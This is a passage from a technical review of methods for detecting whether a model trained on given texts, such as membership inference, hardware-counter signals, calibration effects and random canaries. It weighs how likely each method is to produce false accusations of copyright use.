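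GPT-4o had an AUC of 0.82 on paywalled text and 0.64 on the free previews of the same books. This gap might reflect differences in the writing rather than OpenAI's having obtained the full texts, because previews consist largely of chapter openings, which read differently from the rest. Near the paywall, the difference was small and in the other direction, with an AUC of 0.80 for the free passages just before it and 0.74 for the paywalled passages just after. Rosenblat and colleagues therefore treat the paywall comparison as secondary.

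The study supports only the conclusions that GPT-4o recognised these older books more often than these newer ones, and that training on the older ones is a plausible reason.

### Reading familiarity from the processor

TranScope needs no confidence scores or other output from the model. In *TRANSCOPE*, Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues (2026) run a model on their own computer and record more than 290 hardware counters, such as how often the processor has to look up where a piece of memory is stored. They report 98% accuracy, with a false positive rate of 1.5%, and present the tool as a way to check for copyright violations. Intel reproduced their measurements.

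The paper attributes the signal to where tokens are stored in memory. A language model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, gives each token a number, and common tokens tend to get low numbers. Each number points to a row in a table in memory. In the paper's example, "China" is 2859 and "virus" is 3142, so they are 283 rows apart, while "Kyiv" is 27631 and "invasion" is 18204, which puts them 9427 rows apart. Text made of common words therefore uses a compact part of the table, while text with rarer words makes the processor read rows that are farther apart.

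But this mechanism can't show whether a developer trained on a given article, because a text's token numbers depend only on the text and the tokenizer. If two copies of a model share a tokenizer and only one was trained on the article, both still look up the same rows of the table in the same order when processing it. Through this mechanism, the counters can reflect only how common the article's words were in the text used to build the tokenizer.

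For language models, Kalyanapu and colleagues avoid the difficulty by choosing to "treat out-of-distribution detection as equivalent to membership inference attacks". They argue that nobody cares whether the model trained on an exact sentence if it got the private information in that sentence some other way. That may be true of a social security number, but not of a newspaper whose complaint is about its own articles, since the model could have learned the same vocabulary from any other newspaper.

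The accuracy figures also come from very easy comparisons. The 98% comes from separating summaries of medical research grants from the emails of Enron, the bankrupt energy company, using tokenizers built from one or the other. Most of the remaining language tests separate film reviews or other real text from random tokens. The image tests use no tokenizer, so their signal must have another source, but they are also easy because they compare photographs with random noise. None of these results gives a false positive rate for texts of the same kind as the training data, which is the rate a court would need.

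In a more realistic test, the researchers ran a GPT model with a 2019 cutoff on New York Times articles from 2019 and from 2020 to 2023. The 2019 articles caused 56% fewer reads from main memory. The researchers call these articles only possible members because they don't know whether the developer trained on them. The two groups also differ in date, as in WikiMIA, and news from 2020 onwards contains many names and terms that were rare before. A useful test would compare 2019 articles that the developer trained on with 2019 articles that it didn't. The researchers' own account of the mechanism gives no reason to expect a difference between them.

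### Narrow windows around the cutoff

One remedy for differences in age is to compare texts of nearly the same age. Economists use a similar method, called regression discontinuity, when a sharp threshold decides who gets a benefit. People just above and just below an income limit are much alike, so a difference in their later lives probably comes from the benefit. Meeus and colleagues applied this method to OpenLLaMA by comparing arXiv papers from February 2023, the last month of its training data, with papers from March 2023. The AUC from word counts fell from 0.69, for the collection that spanned many years, to 0.534. The attacks that use the model also fell to near chance.

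Even a one-month gap between members and non-members can bias the comparison. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and a large computer-vision conference had its deadline that month. Das and colleagues found that March papers were about 25 times as likely as February papers to contain "GPT-4" or a label from that conference's template. This small bias was enough to match the best attack. Using words that marked February papers, they caught 2.7% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, slightly more than the attack's 2.5%.

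The method also requires knowing the cutoff, which may be well before the release date, and having plenty of text from both before and after it. arXiv gets more than 10,000 papers a month, whereas a publisher of crime novels might release two or three books. Rosenblat and colleagues instead left out every book from the cutoff year to avoid uncertain labels, but this widens the age gap between the books being compared.

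### Weighting the non-members

When the groups already differ, an investigator can give more weight to the non-members that look most like members. Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, borrow this from medical research. Training on a record is the treatment, the attack's score is the outcome, and the difference between the groups is a confounder, like the age of patients who chose a drug for themselves. They train a classifier to estimate the probability π that a record belongs to the member group, from its content alone, and weight each non-member by

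weight = π / (1 − π)

In one experiment, 90% of the members were clean CIFAR-10 photographs and 10% had added noise. The non-members had the reverse proportions. If the groups are equally large, a clean photograph has π = 0.9 and a weight of 9, and a noisy one has π = 0.1 and a weight of 1/9. Among 1,000 non-members, the 100 clean photographs then count as 900 and the 900 noisy ones as 100, which matches the members' mix. Weighting lowered the loss's AUC from about 0.72 to 0.63. A proper comparison with non-members from the same mix gave 0.65.

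The method also worked on a much stronger shift. Even and colleagues fine-tuned a small Pythia model on titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration and used titles from Trump's second administration as non-members. Weighting reduced the AUC from above 0.95 to about 0.6, close to the result for randomly held-out Biden titles.

Weighting reduces the effective sample size, and the loss grows with the size of the shift. In the CIFAR-10 example, 100 photographs carry 90% of the weight, so the 1,000 non-members are equivalent to only about 120 equally weighted ones. Weighting also cannot correct for members that have no counterpart among the non-members. A hard date split can easily cause this problem. If every non-member mentions 2023 and no member does, π is near 0 or 1 for every text. Even and colleagues rule this out by assuming that any member could also have been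 a non-member.

The weights also correct only for differences that the classifier captures. In a simulation where the true AUC was 0.561 and the shift raised the measured AUC to 0.669, exact weights gave 0.562. Weights that a classifier learned from the data gave 0.595, leaving nearly a third of the bias. The method estimates an average over many records, so it can show that an attack's reported success was inflated, but not whether one flagged record was a false alarm.

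### Controlling for surface differences inside the model

A last group of tests looks for memorisation in a model's internal activations and tries to subtract whatever the texts alone would explain. Results from an earlier method, a probe (a simple classifier that reads the activations), show why this correction is needed. The probe had an AUC of 0.70 on WikiMIA, where the compared texts differ in date, but only 0.54 and 0.52 on models that researchers had deliberately contaminated with test questions, where the dates did not differ.

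Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, shows that a simple correction for surface differences between the inputs fails. In this method, an investigator trains a probe on the activations and a classifier on surface features such as letter sequences and text length, then attributes any extra accuracy of the probe to memorisation. In simulations without any contamination, the method's false positive rate ranged from 3% to 99%, depending on how many surface features the investigator included. A classifier with many features and few examples learns poorly, so the probe outperforms it by a large margin even when the model has memorised nothing.

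Braun's alternative is to measure how the probe's accuracy changes from the first layer to the last. The probe can detect a difference in vocabulary at the first layer, before the model has computed anything, so memorisation should appear as a rise in accuracy at later layers. But surface differences can also become easier or harder to detect in later layers. To correct for this, the investigator splits known non-members into two groups that differ in surface features, measures how the probe's accuracy changes across layers for them, and subtracts that from the original measurement. The investigator applies the probe only to the question, because otherwise it could pick up whether the answer is easy for the model.

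In simulations, this kept the false positive rate near the intended 5%. On real Pythia models, however, the profile to be subtracted depended heavily on how the non-members were split. Its standard deviation across splits was 1.3 to 1.56 times that of the random variation the test already allowed for, so including both makes the total spread 1.6 to 1.9 times as wide as the test had assumed. This raised the p-value of the only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

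Braun also requires the groups to be comparable before the test is run. Someone who sees only the texts should be unable to guess which group each came from. Groups divided by date or taken from different sources fail this condition, and the procedure gives no verdict on them. Randomly assigning whole documents, or random strings that an owner plants in advance, meets the condition exactly. A set of new questions written to match an old benchmark can come close, but few benchmarks have one.

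With all these safeguards in place, the test found no contamination in any comparison it accepted, including those with models that researchers had contaminated on purpose.

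## How calibration, later training and architecture change the scores

Even with well-matched inputs, a confidence of 0.99 can be ordinary in one model and exceptional in another, because scores depend on the network's design, how the developer trained it, and any adjustment to its output. Some changes to these raise or lower every score but keep the inputs in the same order, so the investigator only needs a new threshold. Others reorder the inputs, which changes how well confidence separates members from non-members.

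### Temperature scaling

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the networks of the time were poorly calibrated and that a very simple correction worked well on most datasets. The developer divides every logit by the same number, the temperature T, before applying the softmax:

p(class i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit for class i. The developer usually picks the temperature T that gives the lowest loss on held-out data. For a photograph with logits of 4 for robin, 2 for wren and 1 for magpie, the confidence in "robin" is 0.84 at a temperature of 1. It falls to 0.63 at 2 and rises to 0.99 at 0.4. Neither change involves further training, and accuracy stays the same because the top class never changes.

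An outsider who receives all the class probabilities, not just the top one, can make the same adjustment without the logits. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) shows that raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1 has the same effect.

With two classes, temperature scaling changes the threshold but not the order of the photographs. The confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits, so the photograph with the larger gap has the higher confidence at any temperature. With three or more classes, the confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is divided, and the order can change. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives an example equivalent to one photograph with logits of 1, 0 and 0 and another with logits of 3, 2.9 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their confidences are 0.58 and 0.51. At a temperature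 of 3, they are 0.41 and 0.43, so the second photograph then has the higher confidence.

The same paper argues that such swaps are very rare, because two photographs tie only at isolated temperatures. But once the temperature passes that tie, the pair stays swapped, so a large change in temperature can reverse the order of many pairs.

The likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, can also give the wrong answer if the investigator doesn't know that the developer has applied a temperature. Suppose a two-class network gives a photograph a score, log(p / (1 − p)), of 6.0. Reference models trained without the photograph give it an average score of 4.4, and those trained with it average 6.0, both with a spread of 0.5. The score is then about 170 times as likely if the photograph was in the training set. With a temperature of 2, the network's score would be only 3.0, which is more than a million times as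 likely if the photograph was not in the training set. Applying the same temperature to the reference models would halve their averages and spread, which would restore the original ratio.

### False positives in different networks

In *To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2021) measured how much an attack's false positives depend on the network and on the images. They trained a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and an EfficientNetB0 on 12,500 CIFAR-10 photographs. For each network, they trained one shadow model with the same design to set the attack's threshold.

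They ran three attacks. One used the highest probability, one used the three highest, and one used how evenly the probabilities were spread. The results were broadly similar. The table gives the share of images that the highest-probability attack flagged as members. Only the first row covers actual members.

| Images | Small network | ResNet-18 | EfficientNetB0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | 87.5% | 92.3% | 79.6% |
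| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.4% | 44.8% | 50.0% |
| Generated imitations of CIFAR-10 | 55.0% | 51.6% | 55.8% |
| Cat faces | 39.4% | 44.9% | 52.4% |
| Photographs of nearly the same classes (STL-10) | 39.1% | 32.7% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 29.6% | 14.8% | 19.0% |
| House numbers | 13.1% | 6.3% | 20.8% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs with scrambled pixels | 87.4% | 58.4% | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs with values multiplied by 255 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 91.0% |

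A flag has a likelihood ratio of about 2 in every network when the alternative is a new CIFAR-10 photograph. When the alternative is a house number, the ratio is about 15 for the ResNet-18. When the alternative is scrambled pixels, the ratio is about 4 for the EfficientNetB0 and 1 for the small network. A false positive rate measured on one network can therefore be badly wrong for another, even if both trained on the same photographs.

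The real photographs roughly follow the usual pattern, with fewer false positives on less familiar images. The rescaled images don't, which is expected for ReLU networks on inputs far from the training data. The theorem about ReLU networks doesn't cover EfficientNetB0, which uses a different activation function, but that model was nearly as confident. False positives on scrambled pixels matter less in practice, because nobody is likely to accuse a developer of training on them. The generated images are a more serious problem because they look like the training data, so an investigator can't filter them out as unfamiliar, and a generator can produce any number of them.

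In a fourth experiment, Hintersdorf and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on 8,232 photographs of 120 dog breeds. The highest-probability attack identified 84% of these photographs as training data, but it also flagged 39% of the held-out photographs. The network's confidence averaged 0.9985 on the held-out photographs that were flagged and 0.758 on those that were not. But the whole dog collection comes from ImageNet, so the network may already have trained on many of the held-out photographs, which would make them harder to distinguish from the training photographs.

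The networks were also heavily overfitted. The three CIFAR-10 networks correctly classified at least 99% of their training photographs but only 59% to 71% of new ones, so the exact rates are a poor guide to networks that generalise well. Each experiment was run only once.

### Whether better calibration exposes members

Hintersdorf and colleagues argue that overconfidence protects the privacy of training data. If a network assigns close to full confidence to its predictions on every input, high confidence is little evidence that an input was in the training set. Calibration would remove this protection by lowering the confidence on new inputs, so a developer would have to choose between calibrated probabilities and privacy.

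They measured calibration by the expected calibration error. It is computed by grouping predictions by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. For example, a group with an average confidence of 84% and an accuracy of 65% has a gap of 19 percentage points.

They then compared the standard networks with four modified versions:

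- Label smoothing changes the targets during training. With 120 breeds and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the target is about 0.90 for the correct breed and 0.0008 for each of the others, instead of 1 and 0.
- A Laplace approximation takes a trained network and replaces its final weights with a range of plausible values around them, then averages the predictions.
- Temperature scaling, here with a temperature of 10, was meant as a defence and not as a correction.
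- Weight decay penalises large weights throughout training, which makes it harder for the network to fit individual examples.

| Version | Calibration error, dogs | AUC from highest probability, dogs | AUC from top three, dogs | Calibration error, CIFAR-10 | AUC from highest probability, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 0.781 | 0.783 | 24.0% | 0.775 |
| Label smoothing | 5.8% | 0.856 | 0.862 | 13.3% | 0.871 |
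| Laplace approximation | 5.6% | 0.782 | 0.784 | 8.7% | 0.753 |
| Temperature of 10 | 51.0% | 0.698 | 0.796 | 22.0% | 0.736 |
| Weight decay | 11.9% | 0.618 | 0.619 | 17.0% | 0.512 |

Label smoothing fits the claim, since it improved calibration and made members easier to identify. The Laplace approximation does not fit it, because it reduced the calibration error at least as much on both datasets, but the AUC stayed the same on dogs and fell slightly on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 it lowered the false positive rate from 45% to 28%, but also the share of members identified, from 92% to 64%. A stricter threshold would have mostly the same effect, so the lower false positive rate does little to support the claim.

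Weight decay is a stronger counterexample. Compared with the standard networks, it improved calibration on both datasets and made members much harder to identify, although accuracy on new photographs of dogs fell from 60% to 48%. Hintersdorf and colleagues present it as a defence that conflicts with calibration because its calibration error was higher than that of label smoothing.

The calibration error can't settle the question because it describes only new photographs, while identifying members depends on the difference in a network's confidence between new photographs and those it trained on. The published averages imply that label smoothing lowered the dog network's average confidence on new photographs from about 0.85 to 0.59. On training photographs, the target was still 0.90, and the network classified nearly all of them correctly, so the difference probably grew considerably.

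The Laplace approximation is less able than label smoothing to widen the gap in confidence between members and new photographs. *How does Bayesian Sampling help Membership Inference Attacks?* (2025) describes a version that changes only the last layer, so if a member and a new photograph produce the same features, they get the same confidence as each other both before and after the change. Label smoothing requires retraining the whole network. It also raised accuracy on new dog photographs from 60% to 65%, so its effect on membership inference may not come from calibration.

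Temperature can substantially change the order of the inputs. Setting it to 10 lowered the AUC on dogs from 0.781 to 0.698, so it must have changed the order of at least 8% of the pairs of a member and a non-member. The attack that uses the top three probabilities did slightly better than before, so the evidence of membership was still in the output. Even a model that returns no probabilities can reveal members. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) altered the input and checked whether the predicted label stayed the same, which identified members about as well as attacks that use probabilities. Of the defences they tried, only strong weight decay and differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one record, gave meaningful protection.

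### Later tests of label smoothing

Several other papers also found that label smoothing makes members easier to identify, and they offer a more specific explanation than calibration. According to *On the Effectiveness of Regularization Against Membership Inference Attacks* (2020), the network may overfit the smoothed targets. It learns to give the wrong classes almost equal probabilities on a training photograph of a robin, but on a new robin photograph it may still give wren a much higher probability than magpie. *Membership-Doctor* (2022) also reports that the probabilities of the wrong classes are spread more evenly for members than for non-members.

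This explanation predicts that the result depends on what information the attack uses, and the 2020 paper found that it does. On CIFAR-100, label smoothing reduced a loss threshold's advantage over guessing by 32% but increased the advantage of an attack that uses the output probabilities by 59%. The effect of weight decay on the probability-based attack depended on its strength. On CIFAR-10, a weak setting increased the attack's advantage by 36%, and a setting 200 times as strong reduced it by 92%.

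The effect of label smoothing on membership inference depends on both the data and the attack. Kaya and Dumitras (2021), in *When Does Data Augmentation Help With Membership Inference Attacks?*, concluded that label smoothing "consistently amplifies the risk". Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, tested this with LiRA, training 128 networks for each method. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, label smoothing raised the share of members identified on CIFAR-100 from 34.2% to 39.2% but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 8.2% to 5.2%. A simple threshold on the highest probability had suggested an increase on every dataset.

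Lowering a model's confidence can also protect members, depending on how the developer does it. *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (2023) describes a defence that trains on much softer targets than ordinary label smoothing, penalises confident predictions, and alters the output so that the network behaves similarly on training and new data. This defence kept the risk low, whereas label smoothing raised the share of members identified in a set of hospital records from 3.9% to 5.6%.

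*On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) presents a theoretical model in which the attacker exploits overconfidence, which seems to contradict Hintersdorf and colleagues. The two accounts are compatible if they concern overconfidence on different inputs. An attacker can use high confidence to identify training examples if the network is overconfident mainly on those examples, but not if it is overconfident on every input.

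### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Convolutional networks such as ResNet apply small filters across an image, while vision transformers divide it into patches and relate every patch to the others. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image models and found non-convolutional ones, including the vision transformer ViT, among the best calibrated. These models' calibration also worsened more slowly as the researchers corrupted the images. For one convolutional family, increasing the pre-training data from 1.3 million to 300 million images had no consistent effect on calibration, so the researchers suspected that architecture was a major cause of the differences.

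The difference between architectures is less clear in newer models. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested the convolutional model ConvNeXt and the transformers BEiT and EVA. All three tended to be underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt was more accurate than the older ViT (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher calibration error (0.094 against 0.038). Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for ViT, so most of ConvNeXt's disadvantage came from the scale of its confidence scores.

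On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of similar photographs, calibration error rose by between 0.016 and 0.051 for the older models and fell by between 0.022 and 0.037 for the newer ones. The newer models were underconfident to begin with, and their accuracy fell relative to their confidence, as it usually does under a shift, which offset the underconfidence. They had not become better at recognising unfamiliar images. A correction fitted to familiar images can therefore worsen calibration on unfamiliar ones. For EVA, temperature scaling raised the calibration error on the most heavily corrupted images by 0.034.

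When Hekler and colleagues trained models further on four medical collections, convolutional models were better calibrated than transformers on all four. On corrupted images of skin lesions, the newer models also lost their unusual behaviour, and calibration error rose as the corruption increased. Hekler and colleagues therefore attribute the behaviour on ImageNet to training, especially pre-training on large amounts of similar data, and not to architecture. This is an inference, because they did not vary these factors separately.

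Studies from 2026 also give no general ranking. In *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026), the convolutional EfficientNet-B0 had a calibration error of 0.034 on blood-cell images from an outside source, and the small transformer ViT-Tiny had 0.091. Temperature scaling did not change ViT-Tiny's result because the best temperature on the fitting data was 1.00. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite images under simulated cloud, and temperature scaling raised calibration error for some models and lowered it for others. The ranking can also depend on the measure. In *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025), ViT scored better than ResNet on one measure at every level of image brightness, but on another measure the better model varied with the level.

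Claims about training data depend on the confidence itself, so calibration error is only indirectly relevant to them. In *Examining Trends in Out-of-Domain Confidence*, Qadeer, Chau and colleagues (2021) measured the average confidence of two networks trained on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 averaged 0.959 on new CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.863 on house numbers, while a network called DLA averaged 0.982 and 0.845. The gap was about 40% larger for DLA, though both networks were trained on the same photographs. A ResNet-18 trained on handwritten digits reversed the usual pattern and approached 100% confidence on random noise. An investigator therefore needs reference models of the right kind to learn what scores to expect, as Suri and colleagues found for distribution inference.

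### Perplexity and tokenisers

Perplexities from different language models can also be on different scales, because the models don't all divide text into the same tokens. Perplexity depends on the average loss per token, so a model that uses fewer, longer tokens can have a higher perplexity even if it predicts the passage better overall.

Suppose a passage is 1,200 bytes long. Model A splits it into 300 tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and model B splits it into 240 tokens with an average loss of 2.4. Their perplexities are 7.4 and 11.0, which makes the passage look more familiar to model A. To compare the models fairly, the investigator divides the total loss by the length in bytes, which is the same for both, and by ln 2 (0.693) to convert nats to bits:

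bits per byte = (number of tokens × average loss) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

Model A: (300 × 2.0) / (1,200 × 0.693) = 0.72

Model B: (240 × 2.4) / (1,200 × 0.693) = 0.69

Model B assigned the whole passage a higher probability. The investigator also has to give both models the same preceding text and score the same part of the passage, since a model predicts the opening of a passage less well than the rest.

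Measuring loss in bits per byte does not correct scores that select individual tokens, such as Min-K%. One model's tokeniser may keep a rare surname whole, with a loss of 9, while another's may split it into three pieces with losses of 6, 2 and 1. The total loss is the same, but the least likely token has a loss of 9 in the first model and 6 in the second, so their Min-K% scores will differ.

A lower figure for model B is also not evidence that its developer trained on the passage, because model B may be the better model overall. The two models differ here by about 0.03 bits per byte. If model B's figure is lower by the same amount on similar passages that neither developer could have used, the result on the disputed passage is not unusual.

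### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

Most commercial language models are trained further after they have learned to predict ordinary text. One form of this training, instruction tuning, uses example requests and good answers. It shifts the model's predictions toward the form of a conversation, so its loss may rise on a page from a novel and fall on a clear explanation of photosynthesis, whether or not either text was in the original training data.

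Tuning changes the loss by different amounts on different styles of text, so the investigator can't correct for it just by choosing a new threshold. For example, the original model might have a loss of 2.0 on a novel it trained on and 2.2 on an encyclopedia article it did not. If tuning raises the loss on the novel to 2.4 and lowers the loss on the article to 2.1, the article now looks more like training data than the novel does. Banaei and colleagues' late-stage training on scientific papers had a related effect on unseen papers. GPT-OSS 20B, which kept predicting the start of a chat, is a more extreme case.

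Reinforcement learning changes confidence by rewarding some answers more than others. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. The ideal result of such training is

p_new(answer) ∝ p_old(answer) × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the earlier model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the first earns a reward of 1 and the second earns nothing, a β of 0.5 raises the first answer's probability to 0.92. The higher confidence reflects the reward, and the model need never have trained on a document containing that answer.

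Reinforcement learning can also hide a text's use in training. A developer may give the model a benchmark question, let it write a solution, and reward it if the final number is right. The model isn't usually trained to predict the question and may never receive the benchmark's written solution, so its loss on both could stay much the same.

If the developer has released the model from before these stages, that version is better to test for claims about the original training data. Testing it doesn't help when the dispute is about the later training.

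### Distillation and text from other models

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student may learn from the teacher's probabilities or, for language models, from text the teacher generated. Either way, it can pick up some of the teacher's confidence on a novel's text without training on the novel. A test might then detect the teacher's training data in a student whose developer never had the book.

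Distillation can also weaken the evidence. Li, Li and colleagues trained student classifiers on the same photographs as the teacher classifiers, but used the teachers' probabilities as targets. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 7.0% of members on CIFAR-10, compared with 8.2% for ordinary networks, and 28.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 34.2%.

Attacks that use only a model's loss may miss some of the remaining evidence of its training data. *On the Effectiveness of Regularization Against Membership Inference Attacks* measured how much one has to change an image before a network classifies it with low loss. For a network distilled on CIFAR-100, using a loss threshold to identify training images was only 22 percentage points better than guessing, down from 69 for an ordinary network. Yet training images still needed changes 64% smaller than new images did.

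A related accusation is that a developer trained a language model on a competitor's output. Low perplexity on that output is weak evidence, because text written by language models tends to be predictable for any good language model. Suppose models A and B trained on similar books and websites, and both give the three possible next words in a sentence probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If human writers use the words in those proportions, model B's average loss on human text is 0.90, a perplexity of 2.5. If model A writes the text and always chooses its most likely word, model B's loss is 0.51, a perplexity of 1.7. Model B therefore predicts model A's writing much better than human writing, even though it never trained on model A's output.

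This can happen even if model A doesn't always choose the most likely word. At a temperature of 0.5, it chooses the three words with probabilities of about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and model B's perplexity is 2.0. Min-K% is also misleading, because at this temperature model A rarely picks the unlikely words that would mark its text as unseen.

Two models can also resemble each other because their developers started from the same open model, bought similar example answers, or trained on a third model's output. A comparison with human text can't rule out any of these explanations. A more informative result would be that model B predicts model A's output unusually well compared with output from other models of similar quality, and that models released before model A do not.

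## Test designs that bound the risk of a false accusation

Before accusing a developer of training on a text, an investigator needs to know how often the test would flag the text if the developer had never used it. Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody can measure this for a large closed model. They propose instead that the owner put something random into the text before publishing it, so that the random choice itself limits the false positive rate.

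### The comparison nobody can make

Suppose a developer has collected a training set that includes a certain novel, and tosses a coin to decide whether to remove the novel before training. Zhang and colleagues define the false positive rate as the probability that the test flags the novel when the developer has removed it. Measuring this rate would take many models, all trained the same way on the same data without the novel. Researchers can do this with small models of their own. An outsider investigating a commercial model doesn't know the rest of the training data or the exact training method, and couldn't afford to repeat the training anyway.

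Investigators usually estimate the test's false positive rate by measuring how often it flags other texts that the developer can't have used. Zhang and colleagues give a toy example in which this estimate is useless. Half of all models trained without the novel predict it well, but no model predicts any of the comparison novels well. The test flags none of the comparison novels, so its false positive rate appears to be zero, but investigators who relied on it would wrongly accuse half of the developers who left the novel out.

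An investigator can avoid this problem by ranking the novel among alternatives that the author was equally likely to have published. But such alternatives are hard to find after publication. Texts from after the training cutoff differ from the novel in age, which is enough to separate the groups in the date-based benchmarks.

Comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff reduces the age difference, but it only helps owners who published something in those few weeks. The texts from just before the cutoff are also poor candidates for detection. A developer whose training data end in April 2023 may have last crawled a particular newspaper in 2022, and recent articles have had little time to spread to other sites, so a model is less likely to memorise them. The model may also have been trained on the comparison texts, because some developers add later data without changing the official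 cutoff.

Maini and colleagues' dataset inference uses unpublished drafts for comparison. Drafts may differ from the finished text, but Zhang and colleagues object, more importantly, that publishing a text changes other texts.

Zhang and colleagues ask the reader to imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random, and that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". Even if a developer removed every excerpt of the books from the training data, the model would still predict the text better with Harry Potter's name than with Leo Osborne's, because its training data would include encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan fiction about Harry Potter. A fair comparison would require changing the name in all of that material and retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues see the same weakness in a real lawsuit, in which authors cited ChatGPT's ability to summarise their books, because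 a model could learn to do that from the books' Wikipedia pages.

Harry Potter is an extreme case, but Liu and colleagues also found a large effect with ordinary news. Near-copies caused their test to flag almost every absent article. They then removed near-copies with a standard deduplication method and retrained the models. Some looser copies survived, and the test still flagged 92% to 99% of the absent articles they came from, at a setting meant to flag 5%. In a similar experiment on Wikipedia text, an auditor who knew that near-copies were in the training data could still tell almost perfectly whether the exact passage was there too. An outsider wouldn't know enough about the rest of the training data to do this.

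### Replies to the argument

An investigator may be able to retrain the model if its developer has published the data and the method. Banaei and colleagues tested this on OLMo 2 1B. A nearly identical reference model gave an AUC of 0.767. Another, which the developer had trained on the same data in a different random order, gave 0.745, so the randomness of training is not much of an obstacle. But this second model used the developer's exact data, which an outsider doesn't have for a closed model. With an earlier saved version of the model as the reference, the AUC was only 0.603.

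An investigator can also pool many documents. With the best reference model, Banaei and colleagues needed 13 pairs of documents for an 80% chance of detecting the use of a collection, at a false positive rate of 5%. With the earlier saved version, they needed 87. But the two documents in each pair were of similar length and difficulty, and one had been randomly assigned to the training data. Outsiders who choose comparison documents afterwards lack this random assignment. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unused scientific papers with unused posts from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

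A third reply is that courts don't require certainty. Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *RepoMark* that US civil courts generally ask only whether a claim is more likely than not, and that DNA evidence is also probabilistic. But a DNA match comes with an estimate of how often a random person would match. Without a membership test's false positive rate, a court can't tell whether a flag makes the claim more likely than not.

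None of these replies gives an outsider a reliable false positive rate for an ordinary text and a closed model.

### Ranking a random identifier

Zhang and colleagues propose creating the alternatives before publication. A newspaper draws a random nine-digit number for each article and puts it on the page, perhaps in code that readers don't see. Researchers call such a string a canary. Later, an investigator measures the model's loss on the article's number and on every other nine-digit number in the same position. If the article's number has one of the lowest losses, the investigator concludes that the model trained on it.

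The false positive rate follows from a short argument. Suppose the model did not train on the page, and would have been the same whichever number the newspaper had drawn. The model's losses put all N possible numbers in some order, and at most k of them can occupy the best k places. The newspaper was equally likely to draw any of the N numbers, so the chance that it drew one of those k is at most k/N:

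false positive rate ≤ k / N

The newspaper drew its number at random from a billion nine-digit numbers, so if the investigator accepts any rank in the best 1,000, the false positive rate is at most 1,000 / 1,000,000,000, or one in a million. This bound holds for any model, so the investigator doesn't need to know anything about the training data or method. A model may well favour 123-456-789, but the newspaper had only a one-in-a-billion chance of drawing that number.

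Instead of measuring a billion losses, the investigator can draw 99,999 alternatives at random. If the real number has a lower loss than all of them, the false positive rate is at most one in 100,000.

The first of the bound's two assumptions is that the owner chose the identifier at random, with every alternative equally likely. Article drafts don't meet this condition, and neither does a number that the newspaper selects after seeing the model's losses. To rule out such selection, it would be sensible to deposit the numbers with a third party before publication.

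The second assumption, independence, is that the choice of number can affect the model only if the developer trained on the page. The imaginary Harry Potter case meets the first assumption but not this one. A meaningless number is safer because nobody will write about it. But another website might copy the whole page, including the hidden number, and the developer might train on that copy. The test would then correctly detect text that came from the newspaper, but it couldn't show that the developer took it from the newspaper's own site. A newspaper that needs to know how the developer got its text could give each syndication partner a different number.

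The bound limits false accusations but doesn't guarantee that the test will detect anything. Even a test that usually misses can provide strong evidence. If it detects 10% of the pages used, with a false positive rate of one in a million, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 100,000. That would raise the probability that a page was used from 1% to 99.9%.

Repeating the same number on many pages should improve detection. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the test detected about 6% of scientific papers inserted once and 79% of those inserted eight times, at a false positive rate of 1%. The 79% figure is rough because it comes from only about 100 pairs. Later training also weakens the evidence. By the end of the training stage, documents inserted near its start had lost at least 79% of their initial effect on the model. Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning weakened the evidence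 less, leaving 89% of the average effect. These figures are for ordinary documents, and random numbers may behave differently.

### Publishing one of several versions

Developers can find and remove strings of random characters quite easily, so an owner can instead randomise a feature that looks natural. Huang, Gong and Reiter (2024), in *A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models*, propose making two slightly different versions of each file, publishing one at random and keeping the other private. If a model hasn't trained on the published files, each has a 50% chance of having a lower loss than its private version. With 20 files, the chance that 15 or more published versions have the lower loss is only 2.1%.

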